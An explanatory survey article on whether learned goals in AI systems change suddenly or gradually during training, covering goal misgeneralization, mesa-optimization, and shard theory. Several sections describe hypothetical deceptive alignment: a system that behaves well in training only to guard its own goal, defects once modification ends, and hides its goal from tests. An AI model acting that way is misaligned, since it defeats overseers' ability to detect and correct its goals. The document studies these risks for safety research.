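# Whether learned goals change suddenly or gradually during training

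## What a learned goal is, and what a sudden change in one would be

In machine learning, a learned goal is what a trained system steers toward, judged by its behavior. It may differ from the objective its designers set for training. Researchers disagree about whether such goals arise and change in a few short episodes or gradually over a whole training run. The answer matters for noticing a bad goal in time to correct it.

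### A training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets those numbers. A program feeds the network a batch of examples, scores the output, works out which direction of change in each parameter would improve the score, and moves every parameter a little in that direction. The list of directions is the gradient, and each such move is a gradient step. A training run consists of thousands or millions of these steps. The score is called a loss if lower is better and a reward if higher is better. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls whatever the training process optimizes the base objective.

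In reinforcement learning, the examples are the system's own attempts. An agent (a system that takes actions) plays a game or tries a task. The gradient steps then raise the probability that it will repeat actions that earned more reward than expected.

Language models go through several stages of training, starting with pretraining on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then continues from the existing weights with narrower material: example answers to imitate, pairs of answers with the better one marked, or tasks with checkable solutions, on which developers use reinforcement learning. The developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each of these stages, and *Represented but misread* (2026) used these checkpoints to follow a change from one stage to the next. Checkpoints can also be much closer together. *From Training Exposure to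 Membership Evidence* (2026), which repeated the later training of an OLMo 2 model, saved one every 1,000 updates during supervised fine-tuning, every 500 during preference optimization and every 200 during reinforcement learning.

That spacing limits what anyone can learn about timing. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage of only 450 steps for a model in the newer Olmo 3 family. Saving a checkpoint every 200 steps would leave two copies before the final one, and a gradual change over 150 steps between checkpoints would look the same as a change that took five. The steps were also tiny, because the learning rate, which scales each step, was one millionth, an eightieth of the rate in the same study's supervised fine-tuning.

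### Goals that come apart

Different goals can produce identical behavior during training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a maze in which every door is red. An agent that earns reward for reaching doors may have learned to head for doors or for red things, and its behavior in the training mazes can't show which. Observing it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would distinguish the two. In general, testing what goal a system has learned requires situations where the candidate goals call for different actions. A proxy goal is a learned goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere.

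The standard demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and scores only by reaching a coin, which earns 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall. Training covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, or more than 70,000 gradient steps by the paper's settings. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent was as good as before at staying alive, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

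The agent's behavior fits both "go right" and "go to the wall". To separate the two, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and continued through it every time, which favors "go right". The network also had a second part, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. One trained system therefore contained two conflicting proxies, which makes it hard to describe a network as having a single goal.

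Such tests need a baseline, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and the baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The 59.13% figure is therefore little evidence that the standard agent had learned to seek coins, and the small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

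Modest changes to the training levels changed how the agent's goal generalized. Langosco and colleagues found that goal generalization improved greatly when 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues spread the coins over the last fifth of each level and got an agent that went for the coin wherever it was.

As long as the coin sits at the right end of every level, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so an agent could switch from one goal to the other during training, abruptly or slowly, without changing the reward curve. A smooth loss curve isn't evidence that no transition occurred either, because most transitions are too small to show up in the overall loss, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks.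 To find out when a goal changed, someone has to test each checkpoint on levels where the coin has been moved.

A definition by behavior invites an obvious objection, which Hubinger and colleagues raise themselves: anything at all can count as having a goal on such a definition. A bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Langosco and colleagues answer with a comparison of two explanations for an observed path τ through an environment. One explanation treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward function R:

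p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is how plausible each reward function R was beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the probability of path τ for an agent pursuing R. The rival device explanation, p_device(τ), is a similar sum over fixed rules that turn an observation directly into an action. The system counts as goal-directed if its paths are more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The researchers checked this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led competently to the goal's former location was classified as an agent's with probability 0.9999, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it struck a memorized route. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in richer environments, so in practice researchers rely on well-chosen tests and their own judgment. The CoinRun work does not address whether the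 network also searches through plans using an objective represented inside it, which would make it a mesa-optimizer.

Goals also come in degrees. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to reach an object of a given shape and color in a maze. They then placed two objects in one maze and counted which of them the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. From these counts they gave every object a score, such that

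P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice about 90% of the time for pairs held back from the fitting. The training did not require the agents to be so consistent about objects they had never had to choose between. A learned goal in this sense is a ranking with strengths attached, and the strengths can change while the order stays the same.

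### Forming, replacing, spreading, stopping

A goal "changing" during training can refer to at least four different events, and we can infer little about the others from how quickly one of them happens.

An agent can form a goal during training after starting with none. An untrained CoinRun agent, for example, presses buttons at random and isn't trying to reach anything. It is hard to tell when a goal forms, because an agent that cannot yet jump over a pit gives few signs of where it is trying to go. When a goal seems to appear suddenly, the agent may just have gained the ability to act on a goal it already had.

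One goal can replace another. Brown and Young tested something close to this by training 96 of their agents twice, with 3 million steps toward one object and then 3 million toward a second. The value that agents had learned to place on features of the first object persisted after the second stage, even when the second object lacked those features. If the two objects shared a feature, such as a shape, that feature gained in strength and the new feature gained much less than it otherwise would have. An observer who saw only the second set of training mazes would report that the goal had been replaced, even though the old values were still present and affecting what the agent learned next. The experiment used toy mazes and small networks, and it compared finished training pipelines, so it shows what survives a second round of training but not how fast anything changed during it.

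A goal can also spread to situations it did not govern before. This is easily confused with a test that exposes a goal the agent already had. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, they changed the level but not the agent's weights. To show that a goal has spread, one has to test an earlier and a later checkpoint in the same situations and find that the later one acts on the goal in more of them. Spread matters especially to people who think of goals as shards, learned influences that are active in some contexts and dormant in others.

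Finally, a goal can stop changing. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses a "crystallization hypothesis" about models that behave well in training as a means to their own ends. In the strict version, once a model does this, its goals basically stop changing, because its efforts are already aimed at high reward and further gradient steps can improve only its skill. In a looser version, the goals keep changing, but much less than they would have otherwise. Carlsmith doubts the strict version because it assumes that goals and skills are cleanly separable. For example, an altruist might agree to stack bricks for a million years to earn a fortune to give away afterwards, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain after every brick to make good stacking more likely. It seems rather doubtful that the altruist would emerge with the same goals and only more skill at stacking.

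Carlsmith also reports an objection from Katja Grace. A great many long-range goals would give a model the same reason to behave well in training, so the reward doesn't hold any particular one in place, and the model might drift from one goal to another. As with the coin at the end of the level, reward can't distinguish between the candidate goals. If Grace is right, a model's goal could begin to drift invisibly when its behavior settles down.

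### Three senses of "sudden"

In the plainest sense, a change is sudden if most of it happens within a short part of the training run, with relative stability before and after. Such a change is called a transition. Drift is a change spread over much of the run, with no short part that contains most of it. Even this distinction depends on two choices that often go unstated.

Whether a change in a goal counts as sudden depends partly on which training run it is measured against. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* started from a pretraining checkpoint at step 1,907,359. The reinforcement learning stage in *WildTrace* lasted 450 steps, about one four-thousandth of that number, though the two models differ. A goal that changed at an even rate across those 450 steps would have changed gradually relative to the stage, but suddenly relative to a pretraining run of that length.

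The choice of what to measure also affects whether a change looks sudden, because a steady change in one quantity can be a fairly abrupt change in another. If the difference between two scores in Brown and Young's formula rises at a constant rate from −6 to +6, the probability of choosing A rises from almost zero to almost one, and about three quarters of that rise happens in the middle third of the run.

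"Sudden" can also describe a switch between qualitatively different solutions, such as from "get the coin" to "go right", rather than a strengthening of the same goal. Such a switch can be slow, because two solutions can coexist in one network for a long time while one gains influence and the other loses it. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" for qualitative shifts in behavior or internal structure, and state that they do not assume these shifts are discontinuous. In much of the literature, the term does not mean that a change is fast, although it suggests speed.

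In the strictest sense, a sudden change is a mathematical discontinuity. In physics, a phase transition is a break in some quantity, or in its rate of change, that becomes perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. A glass of water has so many particles that nobody notices the difference. Some theories of learning describe a similar limit, in which the amount of data grows without bound and the favored solution flips at a critical point. A single training run is finite, each gradient step is small, and the probabilities of a network's actions normally vary continuously with its parameters, so a run can show at most a steep stretch of curve. An experimenter can observe in one run that a change happened within a short window, or that it was a change of kind. But a discontinuity is a property of a mathematical model of training, so the evidence for it has to be indirect,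 such as a curve that grows steeper as the data increase.

"Drift" is also used for a different kind of change, which this section does not cover. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, apply the word to language model agents that depart from their assigned goal during one long task, for example after taking over the records of a weaker agent that had already strayed. In such cases the text in front of the model changes while its weights stay fixed. A learned goal is one that an agent brings to the task, whatever its instructions, and it may affect behavior even when the prompt assigns another goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on an agent whose prompt assigned it a goal in a small grid world. Keys still influenced the agent's behavior, even where there was no door for them to open. The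 study conjectures that associations from training, where keys usually mean progress in a game, compete with the goal in the prompt.

Developers can monitor training with a detector that raises an alarm when some measured quantity changes unusually fast from one checkpoint to the next, but such a detector can miss a gradual change. For example, a CoinRun agent might go for the coin in 95% of test levels early in training, then lose one percentage point at each of the next 90 checkpoints. The alarm would never sound, because no interval stands out, yet the agent would end up going for the coin in only 5% of levels. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed early one would show a loss of 30 points a third of the way through. If goals usually change this gradually, the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the goal has stayed the same.

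## The case for abrupt change: one goal inside a learned planner

A detector that looks for jumps would make sense if goals tended to change suddenly. The main reason to expect this is the view that the trained system is a planner, which searches through possible actions and ranks them by a single objective. Changing that objective would change what the system does everywhere. Hubinger and colleagues set out most of this view in 2019, but they said much less about speed. The claim that such a planner would form abruptly came later.

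### From varied tasks to one objective

Hubinger and colleagues expect training on varied tasks to favor learned search. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network gains nothing by planning its moves. In chess, most positions are new, so memorized responses cover few of them, but a system that searches can work out a good move for whatever position it faces.

They model the trade-off as follows. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which requires completely different behavior. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It can spend the budget on tuning responses, which means dividing it among all N situations. Or it can spend f(x) on building a search procedure that then supplies x bits in every situation. The best amount of search, x*, is the value of x that maximizes the total for each situation:

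x* = argmax_x [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the cost function f(x) is x² and P is 10,000, so the best x is N/2. With 10 kinds of situation (N = 10), search barely raises the total, from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 100 kinds, it raises the total from 100 bits to 125.

The assumption that every situation requires different behavior is strong. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the forum version of this part of the argument, pointed out that the language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy, predicting text. Tasks that look different may therefore create less need for search than the formula suggests.

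A second reason to expect search is that training tends to favor simple solutions. A general method for solving mazes is shorter than turn-by-turn directions through a long maze. With enough pressure toward short programs, training on a single maze could therefore produce a system that solves all mazes.

The next premise is close to a definition. Search needs a criterion for ranking options, and Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if this criterion, which they call the mesa-objective, is "explicitly represented" inside it. After training, the mesa-objective guides the system's actions in both new and familiar situations, and the base objective no longer plays a part in choosing them. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they simply assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

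The argument for abrupt change needs one more assumption, which Carlsmith spells out in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*. People who discuss changes in an AI system's goals often picture a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine", meaning the system's knowledge and reasoning ability. If gradient descent rewrites the slot, the unchanged engine starts working toward the new goal. A small adjustment in one place could then alter behavior in every situation. Humans provide some support for this picture, since they can reason about how to do an unfamiliar task and often do a decent job the first time. But much of what people do comes from habits and impulses triggered by a particular setting, such as taking a cookie when they walk past the jar. Carlsmith considers it a very open question whether neural networks have a separate goal slot at all.

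### How a goal could freeze

Hubinger and colleagues describe what they call deceptive alignment, in which a system does what the base objective requires only because this protects a different goal of its own. In their toy example, a three-by-three grid, the base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B. The agent gets five attempts. After each of the first two, its designers change its objective to A if it went to B. They can't modify it after later attempts. An agent that heads for B immediately therefore gets there once, while one that goes to A twice and then to B gets there three times.

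This strategy benefits the agent only if its goal extends beyond the next parameter update, it has some idea of what training is selecting for, and it expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

A system might get into this position in several steps. It first becomes good at pursuing proxies. Hubinger and colleagues expect this order because pursuing the base objective requires everything that pursuing a proxy does, plus a model of how the two are related. The system then learns about the base objective, perhaps from its ordinary inputs. For example, a system that forecasts technology stocks might read about how companies train AI. It then begins to behave well to further its own goal, but does so imperfectly. It may try to serve both objectives at once or stop cooperating too early. These mistakes reduce its reward, so gradient steps still have some tendency to change its goal.

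As the system gets more competent, it either comes to share the base objective or learns to cooperate completely. In the second case, its own goal has almost no effect on its outputs, so "there is little selection pressure acting to modify this objective." The paper describes the goal as "crystallizing" and concludes that "the objective becomes effectively locked in, excepting random drift" and any pressure toward faster or simpler computation. A transition detector would register nothing from this point on, whether the system was cooperating in this way or had settled on the intended goal.

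This argument, like the deal offered to the brick-stacking altruist, assumes that a system's goals are separate from its skills. If they aren't, a system's own goal may make it worse at the task. In Carlsmith's example, a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who works at a factory farm to earn money for animal charities will probably do the job less well than an equally able person who loves the work.

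A scheming system also spends some of its computation thinking about the training process and checking whether it is time to defect, as Carlsmith notes in *The goal-guarding hypothesis*. A system that simply wanted to do the task would save that computation and might earn slightly more reward. Both considerations suggest that the goal would keep changing after the system started to cooperate. Carlsmith is unsure how far it would change, and can imagine either a minor change or one that continues until the system is obsessed with the task itself.

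### What follows about speed

A goal that stops changing may still have taken all of training up to that point to form. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the order of events at length and relative rates to some extent, but they do not claim that a mesa-optimizer or its objective appears suddenly.

Hubinger and colleagues' argument about rates depends on goals changing slowly. A partly deceptive system ends up deceptive if it works out the base objective before gradient descent corrects its goal, and aligned if the correction comes first. They think the system may well work out the objective in time, because current methods make only a small adjustment after each mistake, while a system with memory that lasts from one episode to the next could build on its earlier thinking. If a few gradient steps could rewrite a goal, the system would have much less time.

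The paper does describe one event that could be sudden, which it calls defection. A deceptive system stops behaving well once it no longer expects anyone to modify it, and its behavior might change completely from one day to the next. But its goal stays the same, and so do its weights if training has ended. Comparing checkpoints from before and after defection would therefore show no change of goal.

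Hubinger addressed speed more directly three years later, in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Part of the talk describes how a system might come to share its designers' objective. Early in training, the system relies on crude proxies, such as a faulty detector for gold coins. Meanwhile, it learns a great deal about the world, including what gold coins are and what its training is for. Gradient descent then replaces the faulty detector with a pointer to this better knowledge. An audience member asked whether this replacement could be continuous, and Hubinger replied that it would be "incremental and continuous". A new circuit, a small part of the network that does a particular job, would develop alongside the old proxies and get better results. Control would slowly shift to it as the proxies disappeared. The question was about a path to alignment, but the same account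 seems to fit any new goal that competes with older ones for control of a system's actions.

### Where the claim of abrupt formation comes from

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, a 2022 blog post, discusses the claim that a planner could appear suddenly. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, and rather suddenly, begins to get new examples right. The post considers what would happen if a reinforcement learning agent memorized a very complex policy and then kept training under mild pressure toward simplicity.

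A circuit that makes plans could be much simpler than the memorized policy. It doesn't have to replace the whole policy in one go. It can take control in one set of circumstances at a time, and the network becomes simpler overall whenever

complexity of the memorized behavior > complexity of the planning circuit + complexity of specifying the circumstances

The post argues that the circuit would take over quickly if it was simpler and better than what it replaced. Its goal could be almost anything, because training selected it only for matching the best policy in the situations that came up. The post compares this quick takeover with human history, in which people went from small tribes to a global civilization in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

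The inequality does give a reason to expect acceleration, because the network needs only one planning circuit, however many sets of circumstances it covers. Suppose the circuit adds 100 units of complexity, memorized behavior adds 10 units per set, and specifying each set the circuit covers adds 2. Using the circuit for one set replaces 10 units with 102, and using it for 12 still replaces 120 with 124. The circuit becomes simpler than memorization at 13 sets, and each further set saves another 8 units. But this arithmetic compares finished networks, so it doesn't explain how gradient descent would build a 100-unit circuit before the circuit reduced the network's total complexity.

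LawrenceC, a commenter on the post, made the related objection that grokking doesn't supply a mechanism, since the experiments that produce it differ materially from the training of language models. LawrenceC thought grokking pointed to a more basic idea, that networks often have simple, general solutions available to them that work only when many components line up. Hubinger's talk also used grokking as evidence, but to argue that training runs tend to reach the same final solution whatever happens early on, which has no bearing on how fast a goal changes.

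The post also mentions Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, who had studied grokking in small networks. They suggested that grokking happens all the time and that smooth loss curves are made up of many overlapping instances of it. The formation of a planner could be one of those instances.

Goals might also change suddenly through reflection. Carlsmith observes that Soares (2023) and Karnofsky (2023) assume that a system will at some point try to understand and systematize its own goals. Training a system to collect gold coins might at first produce only a tangle of impulses toward gold coins, which could be enough for it to do well for a long time. The system might then think about these impulses and decide that it "really wants" as many gold coins as possible over all time. This would be a different kind of goal, and the change could be fast. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this possibility because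 some people show little inclination to reflect this way, and those who do often still care about the short term. The change also might not last. A conclusion that a system reaches during one episode doesn't alter its weights unless gradient steps reinforce it, so without reinforcement the system would have to reach the same conclusion again in each episode.

### Before or after the system understands its training

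When a shift could occur depends partly on when a system gains situational awareness, which means knowing that it is a model in training and how that training works. Carlsmith asks whether goals that reach beyond the episode (the period whose consequences can affect the gradient steps) would come before or after this awareness.

Suppose the goal forms before the system is aware of its situation. A system that collects gold coins might learn the goal "get gold coins over all time", because this earns the same reward as "get gold coins in this episode" so long as the system has no opportunity to give up coins in this episode for more coins later. When it later becomes aware of its situation, it infers that surviving training is the best way to get more coins, and it starts to behave well for that reason. Any abrupt change here is in the system's knowledge and strategy. The goal already existed,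 and may have formed suddenly or gradually.

In this order of events, simple tests work for a period. Designers can offer the system fewer coins now in exchange for more later, see whether it accepts, and train against that choice. *Scheming AIs* therefore says it would help to learn to detect when situational awareness arises, so that developers can shape a model's goals before then.

If awareness comes first, there is no such deadline. An AI scientist might fully understand its training and do nothing about it while its goals kept changing. Much later, it might acquire the goal of understanding as much about the universe as it can, and only then start to play along with training. The shift could come at any point in the rest of the run, and offering the system a trade might no longer reveal it, because the system could turn the offer down to hide its goal. The test would still have some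 value if the system had the goal but had not yet started to play along.

In some analyses, this second order is unlikely. According to them, an aware system soon starts to aim for high reward, for whatever reason, and its goal stops changing shortly afterwards. Carlsmith doubts both steps. Training may be loose enough that a goal earning somewhat less than the maximum reward can persist for a long time.

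Training could also create the long-range goal because that goal leads to scheming, which earns more reward. This is difficult because gradient steps are small, and each one on the way from the old goal to the new one has to increase reward. Making a system's curiosity extend slightly further into the future may not lead to scheming, and so may earn no extra reward. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change to the connections in his brain would make him devote himself to the distant future instead.

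Carlsmith does not rule the path out, since intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable. For example, people once found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve. He also describes an easier version, in which a long-range drive arises as one among many and causes a little scheming. Gradient descent then gives that drive more and more of the system's resources, because each increase brings slightly more reward. The drive could gain complete control gradually in this way.

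### Whether a planner arrives in one piece

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from the winter 2022 cohort of a training program for alignment researchers, argues that learned search is not a distinct thing that a network either has or lacks. If so, the case for abrupt change would be weaker. The essay compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to search through many lines of play, so he or she relies on rules of thumb shaped by years of slower analysis.

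The essay's main argument rests on how current networks are built. A network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and can't repeat one, so an algorithm that repeats a step many times would need a copy of that step in layer after layer. These copies waste space, so a messy stack of heuristics, some of which do a little searching, should perform better. The ability to search would then improve gradually, though the essay accepts that behavior could still change suddenly.

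It also made falsifiable predictions. One was that networks trained on the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit) would not rediscover the standard exact methods. Another was that a language model would use different circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, although one search algorithm could handle both.

Game-playing programs provide only ambiguous evidence. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that normally combines a neural network with a separate tree search, reached a rating of 3,055 with the tree search turned off. According to the essay, its network might have been imitating search with heuristics or actually simulating moves. In the discussion of Hubinger and colleagues' forum post, one commenter argued that a large enough bundle of heuristics could reach any level of play. Another replied with a game in which players take turns adding "A" or "B"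 to a string, and a cryptographic function scrambles the string after every turn. The first player wins if the scrambled string begins with a 1 after ten turns. Heuristics have no pattern to use, so it seems a player has to search. The first commenter agreed and limited the claim to realistic tasks.

There is some evidence that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can learn repetitive algorithms. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cites an experiment by Garg and colleagues (2022), in which a 12-layer transformer had to learn a function from a few examples in its input. It did about as well as a small neural network trained with 5,000 steps of gradient descent on the same examples. The limit on repetition also applies only to a single pass through the layers. A language model that writes out its reasoning uses all its layers again for every token (a word or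 part of a word), so it can carry out a long procedure.

Another weakness in the essay's evidence for gradual improvement is that it relies on a trend across separate models of increasing size. The essay predicts that GPT-2 does a little of this kind of search, GPT-3 does more, and GPT-4 does more still, but each model could have gained its ability within a short part of its own training run.

The best reply on behalf of abrupt change starts from components that are useful only in combination. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that a large part of a search algorithm might have to be in place before performance improved at all. Gradient descent can build such a thing, but the pace is very uneven. Suppose that planning depends on two components of strength a and b, that performance depends on their product, and that training reduces the loss ½(1 − ab)². Gradient descent then strengthens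 the first component at the rate

da/dt = b(1 − ab)

and the second by the same rule with a and b exchanged. While b is tiny, there is almost no push on a, and the reverse is also true. If both start at 0.01, the product takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and only another 2.2 to reach 0.9. If both start at 0.0001, the wait lengthens to 8.1 units, but the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 2.2. A single component with the loss ½(1 − a)² behaves quite differently, and makes its fastest progress at the very start.

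So a network with no separate search module, trained in small steps, could still acquire the ability to plan within a short part of the run. But the logarithm of ab/(1 − ab) rises at a constant rate throughout training, so anyone who could measure the components directly would see the change coming well in advance.

The reply supports the idea that a planner forms abruptly, but it doesn't show that the planner would have only one goal. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* expects networks to develop general problem-solving circuits that serve many different values. People seem similar. A participant in the 2019 discussion remarked that they don't appear to have one objective, and that someone who wants to raise a family may later decide to devote their life to public service. In a network with such circuits, the ability to plan might appear suddenly while the balance among its values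 kept shifting slowly.

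## The case for gradual change: many values built up by reinforcement

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of agents that have many values and no overall objective. Each shard is a context-dependent influence on decisions that gets its strength from past reinforcement. The theory was first applied to people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Turner and others apply the same account to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. If they are right, we might expect a goal to change as a habit does, a little with each experience.

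### How a child comes to want juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. At first the baby moves more or less at random. Eventually some juice lands on its tongue, and the sugar activates an innate reward circuit. A learning process in the brain, called credit assignment, then strengthens the activity that led to the juice, making it more likely to recur in similar circumstances.

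Credit assignment may be quite crude. David Udell, who worked in the same research group, suggests in *Shard Theory* (2022) that it might strengthen everything the brain was doing in the last 30 seconds but not just before. That would include reaching for the juice pouch, but also a kick that happened at the same time. Because reaching often leads to juice again and kicking rarely does, further rewards would strengthen mainly the reaching, until it becomes a dependable response to seeing a pouch.

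Reinforcement then adds earlier steps to the response. In Udell's version, which uses a lollipop instead of juice, a baby happens to cry and the lollipop comes close enough to see. The baby reaches for it and tastes sugar, and credit assignment strengthens the crying as well as the reaching. After many such additions, a child who wants juice can look for it and keep track of where it might be. Udell calls each small piece a subshard and the whole chain a shard.

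The child also has shards for toys and for company, and can't act on all of them at once. Pope and Turner picture the active shards as "bidding" for plans. For example, the juice shard might bring a memory of juice to mind, simply because recalling it has tended to lead to juice before. The outcome depends on what the child can see at the time, so the child may keep turning back and forth between an interesting adult and the juice.

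Udell thinks large shards can also affect which experiences an agent seeks out. Someone might turn down a place at a top law school because they expect it to strengthen an egotistical streak they dislike, even though a lawyer's salary would serve their other goals. Similarly, most people avoid heroin because they know it would be intensely rewarding and would leave them caring much less about everything else. An agent that can foresee such changes has some control over its own reinforcement, which would tend to slow the growth of any value that threatens the existing ones.

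### Reward as a cause of goals

The heroin example relies on a claim that Turner defends separately under the slogan "reward is not the optimization target". Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but a trained agent does not necessarily pursue reward itself.

The update rule in a simple form of reinforcement learning makes the distinction clearer. Suppose an agent in situation s takes action a. The training program then changes the network's parameters θ by

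Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. The learning rate is α, and A is the amount by which the reward exceeded the expected reward. Reward therefore determines how far the parameters move and whether the action becomes more or less likely. The rule works equally well on a network that has no concept of reward.

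Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that were active just beforehand, which are about trash. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it still has no particular reason to press it, because planning to do so has never earned reward. If the robot cares about trash, it may even avoid the button, because pressing it could make the robot care about the button instead.

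A common reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and so should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward, such as heading toward red things in Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red doors. Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will learn the policy that earns the most reward, but they typically assume that it keeps trying every action in every situation. A learner that never tries an action can't be reinforced for it, just as a person who never tries cocaine never gets the reward that would make them seek it.

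This argument is weaker for language models, as Turner conceded in 2025. A model that has read about reinforcement learning already has the concept of reward when its own reinforcement learning begins, so the training may strengthen thoughts about reward, among others. Varied tasks could add to the effect. Training on mazes strengthens a maze-solving computation and training on sonnets strengthens a sonnet-writing one, but both could strengthen a computation aimed at reward. Reinforcement alone might therefore slowly favor one general goal over many narrow ones. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

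The most important fact for timing is that training builds on what a network already has. Turner gives the example of someone who runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear. A small change is enough to make this person run from large furry animals in general. A goal that extends an existing one could spread easily, while a goal with no precursor would presumably take longer to get started. Turner originally described reward as only reinforcing existing computations, but later corrected this because gradient steps can also build new ones.

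### What a change of goal would look like

If shard theory is right, a goal changes when a shard grows stronger, when more contexts trigger it, or when it outweighs other shards more often. Any of these could happen without the others, and there is no central objective for training to rewrite. The child might drink juice more eagerly, start to want juice at the sight of the refrigerator, or begin to leave its toys to get juice.

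The order of experiences should matter, because early reinforcement affects what an agent does next and therefore what it can learn from. In the extreme case, a simple learner assumes the worst about every action it hasn't tried and always repeats the best one it knows, so it never leaves the first route that earns it any reward. In a milder case, Brown and Young's agents still valued features of their first object after training on a second. Dependence on order is only weak evidence of gradual change, though, since early experience could also decide which of two goals appears suddenly.

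A shard theorist would also expect an agent to act on different values in different contexts, depending on what was rewarded in similar ones. This is the main reason to expect no single moment of change. Suppose an agent meets 100 kinds of situation, and the strength of an old shard in them ranges evenly from 1 to 100. A new shard gains one unit of strength in all of them every 1,000 steps, and the stronger shard always determines the agent's behavior. Behavior then changes abruptly in each kind of situation, but these changes are spread over 100,000 steps. If the old shard had a strength of 50 everywhere, they would all happen at about step 50,000. So gradual change depends on the situations being different enough. They probably are if each has its own history of reward, but this is less likely if the agent handles them all with the same general concept.

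Reinforcement can also concentrate change within one kind of situation, because an agent earns reward only for what it actually does. Let p be the probability that the agent acts on a new shard, and suppose that doing so earns Δ more reward than acting on the old one. If training adjusts only the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the update rule above raises them at an average rate of

Δ · p(1 − p)

If Δ is 1, p takes about 1,000 units of time to rise from 0.1% to 10%, and halfway through that time it is only at 0.2%. It then rises from 10% to 90% in about 27 units. An agent with only two values, trained only by reinforcement, could therefore go through a transition.

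The case for gradual change is thus a fairly loose inference from shard theory. Udell uses the phrase "continuous, broadening values" to describe how a child, early in life, faces a changing mix of tasks and picks up an ever wider range of proxies for reward, not to estimate how quickly any one value changes.

### Two goals in a maze-solving network

The best-known test of shard theory is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Turner supervised. It looked for several goals in one network, a 3.5-million-parameter model that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

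The researchers ran the network on 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside its old region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time, nearly two-fifths fewer errors. The network's choice therefore depends partly on the maze, though much of it remains unexplained. Straight-line distance to the cheese also mattered when the number of steps was the same, which would not happen if the network were planning by route length alone.

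Mini and colleagues then looked at a point about halfway through the network, where it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. Eleven of these channels tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at this point in the network to a high value often drew the agent toward the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect, so the network probably has other cheese-seeking parts that they didn't find.

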